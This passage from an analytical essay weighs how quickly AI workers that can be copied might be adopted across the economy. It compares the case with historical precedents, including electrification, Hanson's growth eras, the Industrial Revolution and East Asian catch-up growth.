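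Subtracting delays that AI would not face from a historical adoption time is valid only if the delays came one after another. If building a port and agreeing on a standard each take six years, and both start together, removing the need for a standard saves no time. The estimate also needs to account for any causes of delay that were absent from the past cases, because subtracting old delays can only shorten it.

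### Why copies might settle in quickly

A firm that bought computers in the 1980s had to train every user. Hanson expects the owners of machine workers to train a few intensively and then copy the best of them (*Economics Of The Singularity*, IEEE Spectrum). Retraining the whole workforce would cost about as much as a software update.

Copies might also fit into existing jobs more easily than earlier machines did. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy points out that machines have already replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators, and that rising wages have given firms more reason to automate, yet growth stayed steady. Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely needs accelerating or complete automation, but he answers that past automation took over small pieces of production, each of which required many expensive changes elsewhere at the same time. AI that could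 do everything a person does could take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to the surrounding process. His argument is strong for AI that can do a whole job but much weaker for AI that does 60% of one, because the firm must then redesign the other 40%.

AI can also help with its own installation, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Suppose an installation takes six months of technical work followed by six months of legal review and approvals. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to 6.6.

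### Why the delay might persist

Some obstacles are worse for copies than for people. If one human claims clerk misreads a type of policy, the insurer has a small problem, but copies of the same system would all misread it, and the insurer may be liable for thousands of wrong decisions before anyone notices. Employers also depend on the developer to keep the model available. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered running its most capable models with tools, and a firm staffed by such a model could lose its workforce in a day.

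A trained copy also lacks the *tacit knowledge* of a particular workplace, which is what people there know but have never written down, such as which customer's complaints are serious. It could learn this on the job and pass it on to other copies in the same firm, but it couldn't easily take it to other firms, because each firm has its own customers and would keep its methods secret. In physical work, every site also has its own layout and hazards, and the robots still have to be built.

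Employers may also wait because next year's system will be cheaper. Hanson's growth model includes this effect. A computer is worth buying only when its yearly earnings, S, reach

S = (r + d) × P,

where P is its price, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. At 5% interest, a $100,000 machine must save its owner $5,000 a year if prices are steady, but $39,700 a year if they halve every two years. A firm that would save $20,000 a year should wait about two years, until the price has halved.

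A buyer who follows this rule waits ln(1 + d/r) / d years longer than one who ignores future price cuts, where d is the rate at which prices fall and r is the interest rate. This assumes that the machine never wears out and saves the same amount each year. At 5% interest, the extra wait is 11 years if prices fall by 10% a year, six years if they halve every two years and just under four if they halve every year. Faster price falls increase the reward for waiting one more year, but they also shorten the total wait. Waiting for lower prices could therefore delay the adoption of copyable labour by several years, but hardly by decades.

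An employer who rents AI by the month doesn't have to wait for cheaper hardware, because the owner of the chips bears the fall in their value. Set-up costs can still be worth postponing if next year's system will be easier to install. Competition also shortens the wait, since an insurer that holds out for better software may lose customers to a rival that adopts sooner. Hanson argues in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) that when being first matters, investors start a project as soon as it offers an ordinary return, even if everyone would gain more by waiting.

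### AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will set the pace, not that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. A review on the legal site Jotwell summarises their point as saying that buying more chips can't speed up the slow changes society has to make.

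Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference separate invention, innovation (turning a method into products) and diffusion, each with its own speed limits. Diffusion is slow because firms have to change their organisation and business models, as factories did to use electricity. Slow diffusion then holds back innovation. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it in real work. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

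His figures are already out of date. The slides report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, a level of use that would raise labour productivity by at most 0.875 percentage points. His distinction between having AI and relying on it still holds, but by mid-2026 the share of work hours had reached 6.3%, well above his upper figure.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical and that test scores can mislead. It objects that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology, and that the word "normal" hides this. But an enormous change can still take 50 years, so the objection doesn't address the claim about speed.

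AI may spread faster than electricity did, for two reasons. First, learning by doing need not be as slow as it was for self-driving cars. A self-driving car has to practise where it can kill someone, whereas an AI bookkeeper can practise on old accounts, and what one copy learns can improve all the others. Second, existing firms don't have to reorganise if new ones take their customers. North Carolina's cotton mills electrified faster than American factories as a whole, partly because new mills were built there. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that developers face the same limits on speed before they have a system that can do a whole job. That is a good reason to expect such systems to arrive later than test scores suggest, but a weaker reason to expect their spread to take as long as electricity's did.

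*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the idea that a technology's own logic determines its social effects. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened. If social effects are so hard to predict, confident forecasts of slow adoption deserve some doubt too.

In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour is 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attribute the later date partly to the need for economic deployment. However, the 69-year gap is weak evidence of a long adoption lag, because respondents were told to consider when automation would be feasible and to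 ignore adoption. The gap is mostly evidence that similar questions can get very different answers.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

How adoption speed affects growth depends on what is being adopted. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention.

- A *light bulb* raises output per hour as it spreads, and then stops adding to growth. If it raises output by 5% over 20 years, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year until everyone has one.
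- A *dynamo* is a general-purpose technology, whose improvements and spin-off inventions act like a series of overlapping light bulbs.
- A *microscope* makes research itself cheaper or more productive, and so can raise growth for as long as research continues.

Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for invention, like the microscope. They expect it to raise the level of productivity, but are uncertain about its effect on growth because firms have historically taken a long time to integrate such technologies.

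A general-purpose technology like the dynamo doesn't necessarily make growth explosive. The list of such technologies has 16 examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and American growth stayed near 2% a year through several of the most recent ones. None of the three types of technology describes copyable labour very well. All three raise what an hour of work or research can produce, whereas copying a worker adds hours. By the first section's arithmetic, that could sustain growth even without further inventions.

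### Britain's escape from land

The Industrial Revolution is a closer precedent for removing a scarce input. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, draws on a 2025 study of British economic history by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750. In an economy that still depended on land, this should have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply, but rents stayed nearly flat. The essay infers that land had become less important, most plausibly because steam engines and coal replaced work and fuel that had come from fields and forests.

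Labour could follow the same path if AI replaces it, but the essay points out that labour's share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s. Labour also has many more uses than farmland did. AI still depends on people who design chips, build data centres and run power stations. If the AI sector needed as much human labour per dollar of output as the rest of the economy, the labour supply would still limit growth, however large the sector became. The essay says that nobody has seriously estimated the labour used across AI's whole supply chain, though researchers could do so with present-day data.

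The British case is good evidence that an economy can stop depending on an input that had limited it for thousands of years, but not about how quickly an economy can grow, because British output grew by a few per cent a year at most, far below the 30% threshold. The rents can also be read differently, because Britain imported cotton, timber and eventually much of its grain, and so partly replaced its own land with other countries' land. The case is also the history of only one country, which other countries could then copy.

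### Catch-up growth in East Asia

Besiroglu also cites the double-digit growth of South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and China during their rapid industrialisation. At 10% a year, output doubles in 7.3 years. Clancy accepts that such cases are a reason to give explosive growth some chance, but notes that economists don't usually attribute this growth to a sudden influx of intelligence.

These economies show that people can build factories, move between jobs and adopt new methods several times faster than Americans have. They could do so partly because richer countries had already invented the machines and were willing to buy the products. A world economy growing at 30% would have no richer economy to copy or sell to. The comparison is better for the early years of copyable labour, when AI workers could bring ordinary firms up to the standard of the best. The countries also shared a region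 and an export market, so there are fewer independent cases than countries.

### Hanson's growth eras

The longest comparison, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), covers two million years and describes history as a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson fitted two versions of this model to 54 estimates of world output, the oldest of which are based on little more than guesses at population from genetic evidence.

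| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000–230,000 years | about 2 million BC | about 9 |
| Farming | 860–909 years | 4900–4700 BC | about 7.5 |
| Industry | 15 years, or 6.3 in the version Hanson prefers | 1903, or 2020 in the version he prefers | more than 6 or 9 |

If the next era follows the pattern, growth will speed up by about as much as it did when industry replaced farming. IEEE Spectrum's article puts past jumps at 60- to 250-fold and concludes that output would double in a week to a month, but those factors imply three weeks to three months.

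Hanson's forecasts changed considerably in a short time. His essay on singularities, published in June 1998, used a model of saving and investment and put the shift to fast growth about 150 years away. That same month, he announced the growth-era analysis in a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which suggested a shift within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives a median projection of a shift around 2025 to doubling every one to two years, with large uncertainties. By May 2000 the new doubling time was weeks, and in the December 2000 version it was days, though Hanson added that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this.

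A doubling time of one to two years means annual growth of 41% to 100%. World output grew by an average of 2.65% a year from 2015 to 2022, according to World Bank data cited in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*. At that rate, output doubles in about 26 years. Estimates for 2025 are also close to 3%, so the shift to a doubling time of one to two years had not happened by then.

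By itself, this missed forecast is only weak evidence against the method, because a median forecast has an even chance of being too early. Ordinary growth today also doesn't rule out a shift soon. According to IEEE Spectrum's article, if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would start doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change.

The industrial era's own growth is a more serious problem. In Hanson's preferred version, industry draws level with the older mode in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the two modes' rates, at about 5.5% a year and rising. This is twice the actual rate, and world growth has slowed since the 1960s. When Hanson refitted this version using only data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the next century, but actual growth was 37-fold. The other version came close, predicting 35-fold growth,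 but it needs an extra era with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson finds hard to interpret.

The same history fits a different explanation. *Phase transitions and AGI* favours the economist Michael Kremer's model, in which the link between population and ideas that Davidson describes drives a single smooth acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that modern growth could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new mode. Smooth curves have failed as forecasts too. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

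In a September 1998 mailing-list post, Hanson gave the trendline argument "substantial credence", but wrote that it left a lot of uncertainty without a theory of what would cause the next shift. Copyable labour provides such a theory, though the growth models, much more than the trend, make it plausible.

All these comparisons rest on few cases. Hanson has two transitions between human economies, and even if the next one came from the same distribution, it would have only a one-in-three chance of falling between them in size. With three past technologies, a fourth has a one-in-four chance of spreading faster than all of them and the same chance of spreading more slowly than any of them. Those odds assume a random sample, but historians study electricity, containers and computers because they succeeded, so the measured lags exclude technologies that stalled.
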